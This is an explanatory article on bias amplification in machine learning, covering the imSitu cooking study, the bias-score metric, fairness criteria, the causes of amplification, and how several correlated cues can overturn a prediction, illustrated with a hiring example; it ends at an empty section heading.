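# Bias amplification with several correlated attributes

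## What bias amplification is

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to make predictions in which an association is stronger than in its training data. The association usually links a group of people to something else, such as women to kitchens, men to keyboards, or one race to high risk scores. Models learn these associations because training consists of finding regularities in examples, and their predictions often exaggerate them.

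In machine learning the term goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. They worked with imSitu, a collection of photographs in which annotators had recorded the activity on show and who was doing it, a man or a woman as far as they could tell. After dropping activities that have little to do with people, they had 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 pictures. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and men 33%. The researchers then trained a conditional random field, a type of model that predicts the activity and the person together and so can exploit the links between them, and ran it on pictures it had not seen. In its predictions women filled 84% of the cooking roles and men 16%. (The abstract gives the same result as a rise from 33% to 68%. Those are the gaps between the two shares, in percentage points.)

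Cooking was one of the verbs with a sharper shift. Averaged over all the verbs, the shift towards the gender that already dominated was 5.0 percentage points on the development set and 4.2 on the test set. Only 45.75% of the verbs on the development set shifted that way, so the average shift came from fewer than half of them. The shift was largest for the lopsided verbs, averaging 7.2 points where one gender held more than 70% of the training pictures. For example, men were 87.8% of the people "tuning" something in the training pictures and 100% in the predictions.

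Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with 66 kinds of object in place of the verbs, and found a mean amplification of 0.040 on the test set. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the released predictions and found that the model predicted a man in 75.6% of the pictures when 71.2% had one. When they moved the threshold for predicting "man" until the two percentages agreed, the amplification fell to 0.001. Nearly all of the average measured on COCO therefore came from a general tilt towards men, though the bias for individual objects could still rise or fall. Later experiments still found amplification. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built image sets in which they controlled the link between label and group, and their networks consistently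 amplified partial links.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose a model has to tell whether a photograph shows somebody cooking. The *label*, written Y, is what the model learns to predict, in this case cooking or not cooking. An *attribute* is any other property of the picture, annotated or not, such as a spatula, an apron, tiled walls or the person's gender. People who share a socially significant attribute, such as gender, race or age bracket, form a *group*.

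In the training pictures most of the cooks are women, so gender is correlated with the label. But gender should not affect the prediction, since a man at a stove is cooking as much as a woman is. An attribute that influences the data and is correlated with the label, but should not affect the prediction, is called an *auxiliary factor*, written Z. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses the term both for sensitive attributes and for attributes like the background of an animal photograph, where snow tends to appear with polar bears and grass with cows. Most of the cooking pictures show a kitchen, but people also cook over campfires, so the kitchen is a second auxiliary factor, V, and the two factors can affect a prediction together.

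The model receives pixels, not Z or V themselves, so gender can influence the output only if something in the pixels indicates gender, such as a beard or a dress. That part of the input is a *cue*, and a model that relies on it uses a *shortcut*.

The link between cooking and women is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. In statistics, a spurious relationship is one that is not causal and comes from coincidence or from confounding, where a third variable influences both of the others. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from that meaning and then defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. Taken literally, "non-predictive" is odd, because an attribute that correlates with the label in the training set does help to predict it there. The definition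 should instead require that the attribute have no bearing on what makes the label true.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a spurious correlation more practically, as a misleading rule of thumb that works for most training examples but fails on some. This is closer to how people in the field talk. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, traced how the term is used and found that researchers judge a correlation by its effect on performance or fairness, and not only by whether it is causal. The use of "confounder" has changed in the same way. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), most machine-learning papers that use the word do not mean it in the causal sense, and some use it for the shortcut feature itself.

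### The bias score and BiasAmp_MALS

The 2017 measure rests on counting. Take an attribute *a*, say a spatula, and a group *g*, say women. The bias score is the number of pictures in which the two occur together, divided by the number in which the attribute occurs with any group:

$$\text{bias}(a,g)=\frac{\text{co-occur}(a,g)}{\sum_{g'\in G}\text{co-occur}(a,g')}$$

The score can be calculated the same way for a label instead of an attribute. For cooking and women in imSitu, it was 0.67. With |G| groups, a score of 1/|G| means balance, which is 0.5 for two groups.

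To get from bias to amplification, one computes the score twice, once from the annotations of the training set and once from the model's predictions on new pictures. For each attribute one keeps the groups whose training score lies above the balance point, subtracts the training score from the prediction score, and averages over the attributes. Wang and Russakovsky named the result BiasAmp_MALS, after the initials of the 2017 title. In the notation of Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, who later extended it to combinations of attributes, it reads:

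$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\text{MALS}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{bias}_{\text{train}}(a,g)>\tfrac{1}{|G|}\big]\big(\text{bias}_{\text{test}}(a,g)-\text{bias}_{\text{train}}(a,g)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. The calculation needs no true labels for the new pictures, but it assumes that those pictures come from the same distribution as the training set.

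Small numbers make this concrete. Let there be forty training pictures, twenty of women and twenty of men, with twelve of the women and eight of the men cooking. The score for cooking and women is 12/20, or 0.60. Forty new pictures have the same make-up, and the gender of each person is known, so that only cooking is left to predict. Three imaginary models might then give these results:

| Model | Women predicted to be cooking (of 20) | Men predicted to be cooking (of 20) | Bias score for women | Amplification |
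|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Levelling model | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

BiasAmp_MALS averages over attributes, so adding a second attribute can hide amplification in the first. Suppose 14 of the 20 training pictures with a spatula show men, a score of 0.70, and the exaggerating model predicts 20 spatulas, 11 of them with men, a score of 0.55. The spatula contributes −0.15 and cooking contributes +0.15, so BiasAmp_MALS is exactly zero even though the model distorts both. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang warn that an average near zero can mean either that little has changed or that large changes in opposite directions have cancelled out.

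The cut-off at 1/|G| can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women. Men account for 56% of the people pictured with ovens, which is above the cut-off of one half, so BiasAmp_MALS treats ovens as a male-linked object. But 56% is less than chance would produce with so many men in the dataset, so ovens are actually linked with women. The trained model strengthened that link, lowering the men's share by 0.10. Wang and Russakovsky point out that BiasAmp_MALS counts this as negative amplification, even though the stereotype grew stronger. They proposed a directional metric partly for this reason, and partly because the original cannot separate errors about the object from errors about the person.

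### Bias in the data, bias reproduced, bias added

The exaggerating model's score of 0.75 is 0.25 above balance. The training pictures already contained 0.10 of that bias, and the perfect model, which reproduces the pictures faithfully, shows the same 0.10. The exaggerating model added the other 0.15, and only this part is bias amplification.

Hall and colleagues explain that zero amplification means a model's predictions are exactly as biased as the data, while a negative value means the predictions dampen that bias. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification therefore only reduces the bias to the level of the training set. Zero amplification also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model could predict cooking for twelve women and eight men but pick several of the wrong people, and the counts would not reveal the errors.

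Whether a disparity counts as amplification depends on the baseline, and papers use different baselines. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English-language learners, follows the 2017 idea and subtracts the disparity in the data from the disparity in the predictions. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) also uses the term amplification, but compares text-to-image models with the American workforce. Women are 48% of scientists in the labour statistics and between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the generated pictures, depending on the model. This comparison does not measure how much of the skew was already in the training pictures, where women may well make up less than 48% of scientists.

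### Perfect accuracy and the fairness criteria

*Demographic parity* requires a model to give the positive prediction at the same rate in every group. For two groups, this means Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. The perfect model in the table fails this because it predicts cooking for 60% of the women and 40% of the men.

In general, if every prediction equals the true label, the counts of predicted labels equal the counts of true ones. The bias score then stays the same as long as the new data resemble the training data, so amplification is zero. But the prediction rates also equal the true rates, which differ between groups whenever label and group are correlated. In such a case, a model can satisfy demographic parity only by making mistakes. The levelling model satisfies it, and to do so it has to miss at least two women who are cooking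 and label at least two men as cooking who are not.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticize demographic parity for this. They also point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. They proposed *equalized odds* instead, which requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same true label. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. The exaggerating model fails it even if it makes as few errors as its totals allow, because it then identifies all twelve of the women who are cooking but only five of the eight men who are.

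This defence of the perfect predictor depends on the quality of the labels. Whether somebody in a photograph is cooking is already a fact, but whether a defendant will reoffend is not yet settled at the time of prediction, and the training labels typically come from arrest records, which carry any bias in the arrests. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for this risk. They found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold, but also a large racial gap in false positives, meaning people rated high-risk who did not reoffend. They conclude, it seems rightly, that a lack of amplification should not count as evidence of fairness in such a setting.

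A model can also add its own bias to the same kind of records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that an ordinary logistic regression trained on the COMPAS dataset increased the dataset's racial disparity by 20.58%, measured by a ratio derived from demographic parity. The paper infers that the COMPAS tool itself probably adds at least as much. That inference is hard to reconcile with Wang and Russakovsky, who measured near-zero bias amplification in the actual scores, although the two papers use different metrics.

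To measure *worst-group accuracy*, Sagawa and colleagues sort the examples by every combination of label and auxiliary factor, compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. A "group" here is one such combination, for example men who are cooking, and not a group of people in the sense above. If the exaggerating model makes the fewest possible errors, it is right on 34 of the 40 pictures, or 85%, but on only five of the eight men who are cooking.

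### When the correlation changes

A *correlation shift* is a change, between training and use, in how often auxiliary factors Z and labels Y occur together. Schrouff and colleagues express it as a change in P(Z | Y) while P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) stay fixed, where X is the input. For example, the share of pictures that show cooking stays the same, and so does the way men who cook look, but more of the cooks are men. For a binary label and two groups, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use the ordinary correlation coefficient between label and group, and say there is a shift whenever it differs between two datasets. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish this from diversity shift, in which one dataset has features that the other lacks, such as a kind of stove that appears in the new pictures but in no training picture.

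A *held-out distribution* is test data drawn so that the training correlation is absent, weaker or reversed. In Colored MNIST, for example, handwritten digits are red or green, and the correlation between colour and label in the training set is reversed in the test set. BiasAmp_MALS is little use on such data because it subtracts a score for the training set from a score for predictions on examples that no longer share the training correlation.

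## Why a trained model exaggerates a correlation

### Choosing the likelier answer

If a photograph of somebody cooking shows only hands that reveal nothing about gender, and 67% of such pictures show women, the correct probability that the cook is a woman is 0.67. But a classifier usually has to give a single answer, and "woman" is less likely to be wrong. The classifier therefore gives that answer for every such picture, so women make up 100% of the predicted cooks even though the model has learned the correlation exactly.

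The probabilities themselves exaggerate nothing as long as they are *calibrated*. This means that among the pictures to which the model assigns a probability of 0.67, 67% really do show women, and likewise for every other value. Write Z = 1 for a woman and p(X) for the model's probability given the picture X. Over all the cooking pictures,

$$\mathbb{E}[p(X)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(Z=1\mid p(X))\big]=\Pr(Z=1)=0.67$$

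so the average of calibrated probabilities equals the true share, however much or little the pictures reveal. A hard decision replaces p(X) with 1 if it exceeds one half and with 0 otherwise. The average of these ones and zeros is the share of pictures with p(X) above one half, and nothing ties that share to 0.67.

Most collections of pictures mix clear and unclear cases. If gender were obvious in half of the cooking pictures and completely hidden in the other half, always choosing the likelier answer would raise the share labeled "woman" from 67% to about 84%, the figure in the 2017 imSitu study. This arithmetic doesn't prove that the model worked this way, but it shows that no further cause is needed to reach a figure of that size. Drawing the answer at random for the unclear pictures, with a 0.67 probability of "woman", would restore the right share but reduce accuracy on those pictures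 from 67% to about 56%.

The argument also applies when the group is known and the label is uncertain. In the earlier example of forty pictures, 12 of the 20 women and 8 of the 20 men were cooking. A model that could detect only gender would be most accurate if it predicted cooking for every woman and no man. It would be right on 24 of the 40 pictures, and its bias score for women would be 1.00.

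Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out the size of this effect for an idealized case. By "bias" they mean that a model predicts a class more often than it occurs, with no reference to groups of people. Their result carries over to the cooking pictures if the class is "woman". They assume two classes whose features are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variances, and they take the classifier with the fewest possible errors. If p* is the share of the larger class, its over-prediction is

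$$B=1-p^*-(1-p^*)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p^*\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations. With p* = 0.67, the formula gives a predicted share of 70% when D is 2, 79% when D is 1, and 93% when D is one half. With p* = 0.5 there is no over-prediction at any distance. Leino and colleagues call this kind of bias unavoidable, since any change to the best possible classifier makes it less accurate. It is unavoidable only for somebody who insists on hard decisions and maximum accuracy.

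*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) returned to imSitu and measured amplification in both a model's top predictions and its predicted probabilities. The average was 0.097 in the top predictions, about double what the 2017 paper reported for its own model, and 0.032 in the probabilities. So about two thirds of the amplification appeared only when the decision rule turned probabilities into a single prediction. The other third was already in the probabilities, and would have been absent if they had been correct.

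Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities so that the gender share for each activity stayed close to its share in the training set. This reduced amplification in the probabilities to −0.005, but amplification in the top predictions fell only to 0.067. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. They conjecture that overfitting causes the amplification in the probabilities, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted.

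There is good evidence that some classifiers give each answer about as often as it appears in the training labels, rather than always choosing the likelier one. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. A classifier that minimized errors would call every cat an animal, because 70% of cats kept that label. The network, trained until it fitted every training label, called about 30% of new cats objects. In a similar test, they varied the share of wrong labels in one class from zero to one, and the share of wrong predictions rose almost in proportion. A classifier that minimized errors would have switched from no wrong predictions to all wrong predictions when the share of wrong labels passed one half.

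A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If 30% of the cats in the training set are labelled "object", about 30% of new cats will have one of those cats as their nearest neighbour and get the same label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and conjecture that networks, kernel methods and decision trees behave similarly once they fit their training data exactly. They tested the conjecture on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes such as gender and hair colour. A network that predicted its label with only 80% accuracy still reproduced the label's association with other attributes.

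If the conjecture holds, a hard decision does not necessarily amplify the correlation. But the conjecture covers only attributes that the network could learn to recognize, and only models that fit every training label. In experiments, networks that stopped training early and models with strong regularization (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) shifted towards the more likely answer. So did ensembles, which take a vote among several models. If each classifier predicts "woman" 67% of the time, the vote will nearly always be "woman".

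### Many weak features

In the cases so far, the model's probability has been correct. It can also be wrong, and Leino and colleagues found one way this happens. A *feature* here is a number that the model multiplies by a weight and adds to a total, and the total determines the class. A weak feature gives only a little information about the class.

One experiment used generated data in which the two classes were equally common, so that the decision rule could not cause any over-prediction. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it. The data also included up to several hundred weak features, all pointing to class 1. The best possible classifier gives each feature a weight proportional to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. A weak feature with ten times the variance of a strong one should therefore get a tenth of the weight.

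Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch, gave the weak features too much weight. Each excess was small, but they all shifted predictions in the same direction, and noise in the weak features moved members of class 0 across the decision boundary. In a version with 1,000 weak features, the model put about 74% of the examples into a class that contained 50% of them. The excess shrank as the number of training examples grew. It also depended on the training algorithm. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, showed the same bias when trained by stochastic gradient descent but little when trained by a different method.

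Their proposed correction removes weak features after training. They estimate each feature's influence on the output, keep the features with the most positive and the most negative influence, and set the remaining weights to zero. A search then finds how many features of each kind to keep to minimize over-prediction without lowering accuracy on the training data. For a deep network, they apply this to the last layer, which is a linear classifier on features from the earlier layers. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

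| Data | Over-prediction before | Over-prediction after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" (deep network) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs (deep network) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Synthetic | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

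The correction often works with almost no loss of accuracy, but it is less clear whether it works for the stated reason. It did almost nothing on the synthetic data, which Leino and colleagues had built to exhibit the mechanism. An ordinary penalty on large weights did much better there, cutting over-prediction to 5.7%, though accuracy fell to 71.4%. In the prostate data, only 44.4% of the features pointed to the over-predicted class, so an imbalance in the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. That model's accuracy before the correction was also only 52.7%, which indicates that it had learned almost nothing.

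### Signals that are easy to learn

A third cause is that the group may be easier to recognize than the label. Hall and colleagues designed experiments in which they could vary this, using three standard image datasets, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly assigned half of the original classes a positive label and the other half a negative label. To create two groups, they inverted the pixel values of some images, at a rate of 1/2 − ε for positive images and 1/2 + ε for negative images. At ε = 0 inversion is independent of the label, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the label.

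Inversion has no causal connection with the label, and a network can easily detect it. In preliminary tests, one did so with 100% accuracy on Fashion MNIST and 96% on CIFAR-100. Hall and colleagues measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric, which compares how often the model predicts each label within a group to how often that label actually occurs there. For most settings, they averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the classes.

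Hall and colleagues found no amplification on Fashion MNIST at ε = 0, where there was no bias to amplify, or at ε = 1/2, where the bias was already at its maximum. Between these values, amplification generally grew with ε until ε was close to 1/2. The curve for CIFAR-100 was similar, except that the predictions were less biased than the data at ε = 1/2. They attribute this difference to the few images whose inversion the network failed to recognize.

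With ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, amplification was strongest at the start of training, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly again near the end. The network quickly became accurate on images in the usual group for their label. On the others, such as positive images that were inverted, accuracy started very low and climbed slowly. Hall and colleagues infer that the network uses inversion first because it is the fastest way to reduce the training loss. But inversion predicts the label imperfectly, so the network must also use the content of the image to improve further.

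To test this, they swapped the roles, using inversion as the label and the content of the image as the group. The label was now easier to recognize than the group, and early in training the predictions were less biased than the data, though this dampening largely disappeared later. In another experiment, they blended two CIFAR-10 images, one showing the group and the other the label, and varied which was more visible. The networks dampened the bias when the group was hard to see, and began to amplify it as the group image came to dominate the blend.

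Random errors are a likely reason why bias falls below its level in the data instead of matching it, because they weaken every correlation with the label. Suppose a model cannot see the group at all and gets the label wrong at random in 10% of cases. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men are cooking, it will predict cooking for 58% of the women and 42% of the men, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. A model amplifies the gap only if its errors are correlated with the group.

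Hall and colleagues varied model capacity by changing the network's depth (from 8 to 110 layers), its width, and its weight decay, a form of regularization. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity. They suggest that small networks can learn only the easy signal, while large ones can learn both signals and use the group to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. The best weight decay for accuracy was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

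More training data reduced amplification once the training set had reached a certain size. Very small sets also produced little amplification, perhaps because a network that has merely memorized a few images has not learned the correlation. Overconfidence, the tendency to assign probabilities that are too high, was only weakly related to amplification. These findings come from images with two labels and two groups, and most of the explanations are conjectures that fit the curves. The exceptions are the explanations tested in the swap and the blending experiment, where Hall and colleagues changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it.

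Hall and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, which predicts almost no amplification for a group that a network recognizes perfectly. But the conjecture may not apply to these results, because it covers only networks that fit every training label. Hall and colleagues trained with weight decay and with randomly cropped and flipped images, both of which can prevent such a fit.

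Rare combinations of label and group make the problem worse. *BRIDGE the Gap*, the paper on automated scoring, explains this through the usual training objective, the average loss over all examples. Each part of the data affects the model's updates in proportion to its size. English-language learners with high scores wrote less than 1% of the responses in its dataset, so a model can do badly on them at almost no cost to the average. It then learns what a good answer looks like mainly from native speakers and other fluent students. The paper also shows that the growth of the gap between two groups equals a sum of error differences:

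$$\text{amplification}=(\text{FP}_1-\text{FP}_2)+(\text{FN}_2-\text{FN}_1)$$

Here FP and FN are the shares of each group that the model wrongly scores high and wrongly scores low, and group 1 is the one with more high scores. The formula doesn't identify a cause, but it shows which errors harm each group. In the earlier example of the exaggerating model, women wrongly predicted to be cooking contribute 0.15, and men whose cooking the model missed contribute another 0.15.

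### Theories of amplification

Mathematical models can show whether such a mechanism is enough on its own. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved the training of a linear classifier exactly, in the limit of very many input dimensions. Their data form two clusters. In the relevant case, the same fixed rule assigns labels in both clusters, but one cluster contains mostly positive examples and the other mostly negative ones. An example's cluster is therefore a spurious cue to its label.

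The classifier learns this cue at a rate proportional to v + Δ and the true rule at a rate proportional to Δ, where v measures the distance between the clusters and Δ the spread within them. In the main example, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so it learns the cue about 160 times as fast. The cue alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. Later the classifier relies less on the cue and ends up almost perfectly aligned with the true rule. This agrees with the early peak that Hall and colleagues observed. The final alignment depends on the assumption that the true rule leaves no errors for the cue to correct.

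When the clusters also differ in size, spread and labelling rule, the group with the lower error can change twice during training. At first it is the larger and more uniform group, then the more varied one, and finally the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. Jain and colleagues reproduced such reversals with small neural networks on handwritten digits. A measurement at one point in training can therefore be misleading about which group the finished model will favour.

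Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, study the finished model instead, and they define amplification differently. They ask how far a model's error differs between two groups when it trains on both together, and divide this by the difference between two models that each train on one group:

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f)-\mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f)\big|}{\big|\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f_2)-\mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f_1)\big|}$$

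R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two groups, $\hat f$ is the joint model, and $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the separate models. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. Because the ratio compares errors, it can be high even if group and label are unrelated.

The model in the theory is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The inputs first pass through a layer of random weights, which imitates a neural network of adjustable size but lacks the nonlinear step of real networks. The features of each group follow a normal distribution, and the groups may differ in their variances, in the true relationship between features and label, and in the amount of label noise. The numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow to infinity in fixed proportions. Under these assumptions, the main theorem splits each group's error into a part from label noise and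 a part that would remain without it, and gives formulas for both. Evaluating the formulas requires solving six equations numerically.

The theory predicts that a joint model can amplify disparities even if the two groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many parameters as examples. In a setting with three features for every four examples, a heavy regularization penalty or a short training time kept the ratio near 1. Longer training generally pushed it above 1 in models with more parameters than examples, and below 1 in smaller models.

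That seems to contradict the early peak in Hall and colleagues' experiments, but the networks there could learn an easy cue, which this setting lacks. Early stopping is therefore not a safe general remedy, because it can reduce the error gap in one setting and leave a model relying on a shortcut in another.

The formulas closely matched the measured errors on simulated data, although the measurements were noisy where the values were large. Subramonian and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on coloured digits. They assigned the colours at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong labels. The theory predicted a ratio below 1, and they found one, which confirms the direction of the effect in a real network but not its size. The model trained only on green digits was harmed by the bad labels, whereas the joint model also learned from the cleaner red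 ones.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression on data with one feature that determines the label and another that merely correlates with it. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a heavier penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. A slightly lighter penalty would therefore reduce this reliance but also reduce accuracy. In Hall and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a heavier penalty reduced amplification. Linear regression and deep image networks may respond differently to the penalty, or reliance on a spurious feature and amplification may. Both results imply that tuning a model for accuracy on data like the training set does not minimize its dependence on the correlation.

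### Predictions less biased than the data

Bias shrank in both the swapped experiment and the joint model for coloured digits. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, appear to make a much stronger claim. When explaining how to read their results, they state that predictions can be less biased than the training data but that the opposite "is not possible", though they later describe it as unlikely. They reason that a model cannot become biased towards a group if its data are unbiased.

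They did not test this claim. They compared the gap between groups in the training labels with the gap in the predictions, using five tabular datasets and four types of model, with 50 repetitions for each combination. When they trained on random subsets, so that the gap in the labels varied from run to run, the two gaps mostly rose and fell together. But this correlation does not show which gap is larger, since it would be perfect even if every model doubled the gap in its data. The stated reason does not support the claim either, because it concerns unbiased data, and Hall and colleagues found amplification where the data were partly biased. The logistic regression that increased the racial disparity in the COMPAS records is a direct counterexample.

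In their measurements, decision trees and random forests, which are ensembles of such trees, often gave fairer predictions than the other models, and sometimes fairer ones than the labels they had learned from. If Nakkiran and Bansal are right, the predictions of a single tree that fits its training data exactly should stay close to the proportions in the data. Random forests are harder to explain this way, because voting among the trees should favour the more likely answer.

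Results for generative models are just as mixed. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ten models with three real datasets and separates the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a sensitive attribute. The models amplified between 15% and 44% of these effects. They mostly weakened or reversed the rest, and nearly all the models weakened or reversed the spurious effect in BRFSS, an American health survey.

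## How several correlated attributes add up in one prediction

In Leino and colleagues' experiments, many weak features together shifted predictions because training gave each slightly too much weight. But features can also combine to overturn a prediction even when the model gives each the correct weight.

### Two weak cues and one strong signal

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and the two labels are equally common. The input contains a legitimate signal, one that really bears on the label, which matches the label 90% of the time. It also contains cues to two auxiliary factors, Z and V, and each cue matches the label 80% of the time. The signal and the two cues are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

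Bayes' rule turns these percentages into odds. The signal multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a cue multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the signal points to yes and a single cue points to no, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of yes, a probability of 69%. The cue lowers the model's certainty but cannot change its answer, so a model that has the signal and one cue gives the same answers as it would from the signal alone and is right 90% of the time.

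If both cues point to no, their joint odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, against the signal's 9 to 1, and "no" becomes the more probable answer. If the cues disagree, they cancel out and the signal decides. The most accurate rule is therefore a majority vote among the signal and the two cues, with these results:

| Cues that match the label | Share of training examples | Accuracy of the signal alone | Accuracy of the majority vote |
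|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| One | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Neither | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| All examples | 100% | 90% | 92.8% |

Using the cues raises accuracy on the training data by 2.8 points. Where both cues match the label, they correct all the errors made with the signal alone, which adds 6.4 points. Where neither matches, they turn every correct answer into a wrong one, which subtracts 3.6 points. A model trained for high average accuracy will learn both cues, and the average won't show that accuracy has fallen to zero where neither cue matches the label.

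The loss in accuracy grows when the correlations change. If both cues become random, each matches the label half of the time. Both are then right in a quarter of the examples, both are wrong in another quarter, and they disagree in the remaining half, so accuracy is 25% + 0.9 × 50% = 70%. If the correlations reverse, so that each cue matches the label only 20% of the time, accuracy falls to 32.8%. The signal alone would still be right 90% of the time in both cases.

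According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. In this example the signal is more reliable than either cue alone, but when the two cues agree, they are right 94% of the time, which is better than the signal. Comparing the signal with each cue separately would therefore miss the risk that the model learns a shortcut.

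Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this for logistic regression with unlimited training data and any number of cues that are independent given the label. Let p be the reliability of the signal and ρⱼ that of cue j. The model classifies every combination of cues correctly, whenever the signal itself is right, if and only if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}>\sum_j\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

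In the example, the left side is 2.20 and each cue contributes 1.39, so two cues that point the wrong way overturn the signal, but one does not. Much weaker cues can also overturn it if enough of them point the wrong way, such as three at 70%, six at 60% or eleven at 55%. The cues are all wrong together less often as their number grows. All six of the 60% cues are wrong in only 0.4% of the training examples, so the errors hardly affect training accuracy.

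### The same numbers in a hiring decision

Suppose a firm trains a model on the records of past employees, half of whom did well in the job. A work-sample test, in which applicants do a piece of the actual work, had correctly predicted how 90% of them would do. Two other attributes were correlated with doing well but did not cause it. Of those who did well, 80% had an unbroken employment record and 80% had attended a well-known university. Of those who did badly, the figure was 20% for each.

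An applicant passes the test but has a career break. If the model uses only these two facts, it estimates a 69% chance that she will do well, and hires her. If it also uses the fact that she went to a little-known university, the estimate falls to 36%, and it rejects her. An applicant who fails the test but has no career break and went to a well-known university gets an estimate of 64% and the job. The test changes the decision only for the 32% of applicants who have one of these two advantages but not the other.

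Of 1,000 applicants, 500 would do well, and 20 of those 500 have neither advantage. The model rejects all 20, even though 18 pass the test. Overall, the model makes 72 mistakes, compared with 100 for the test alone.

Adding the university as a second cue also affects the association with the first cue, the employment record. Of the applicants who would do well, 80% have an unbroken employment record. When the model uses only the test and the employment record, 74% of those it hires have an unbroken record, because the test's random errors dilute the association. When the model can also use the university, the share rises to 84%. The association with the employment record therefore goes from dampened to amplified, as measured by the 2017 bias score with people who have an unbroken record as the group.

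It is hard to say which cue caused the rejection, because the model would have hired the applicant if she had lacked either disadvantage. An auditor who starts with a successful applicant and changes one attribute at a time can miss the problem. For somebody who passes the test and has both advantages, the odds of doing well are 144 to 1. Removing one advantage lowers them to 9 to 1, which is still high enough for the model to hire them. To find the problem, the auditor would have to remove both advantages or start with people who already have one disadvantage.

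Alavi found the same difficulty in trained networks. In one experiment, the images contained eight artificial cues that agreed with the label. Randomizing one cue rarely changed a prediction, because the remaining cues outweighed it. Counting changed predictions detected none of the cues in three of five training runs, while measuring how far the model's score moved detected all eight.

### When the cues are copies of each other

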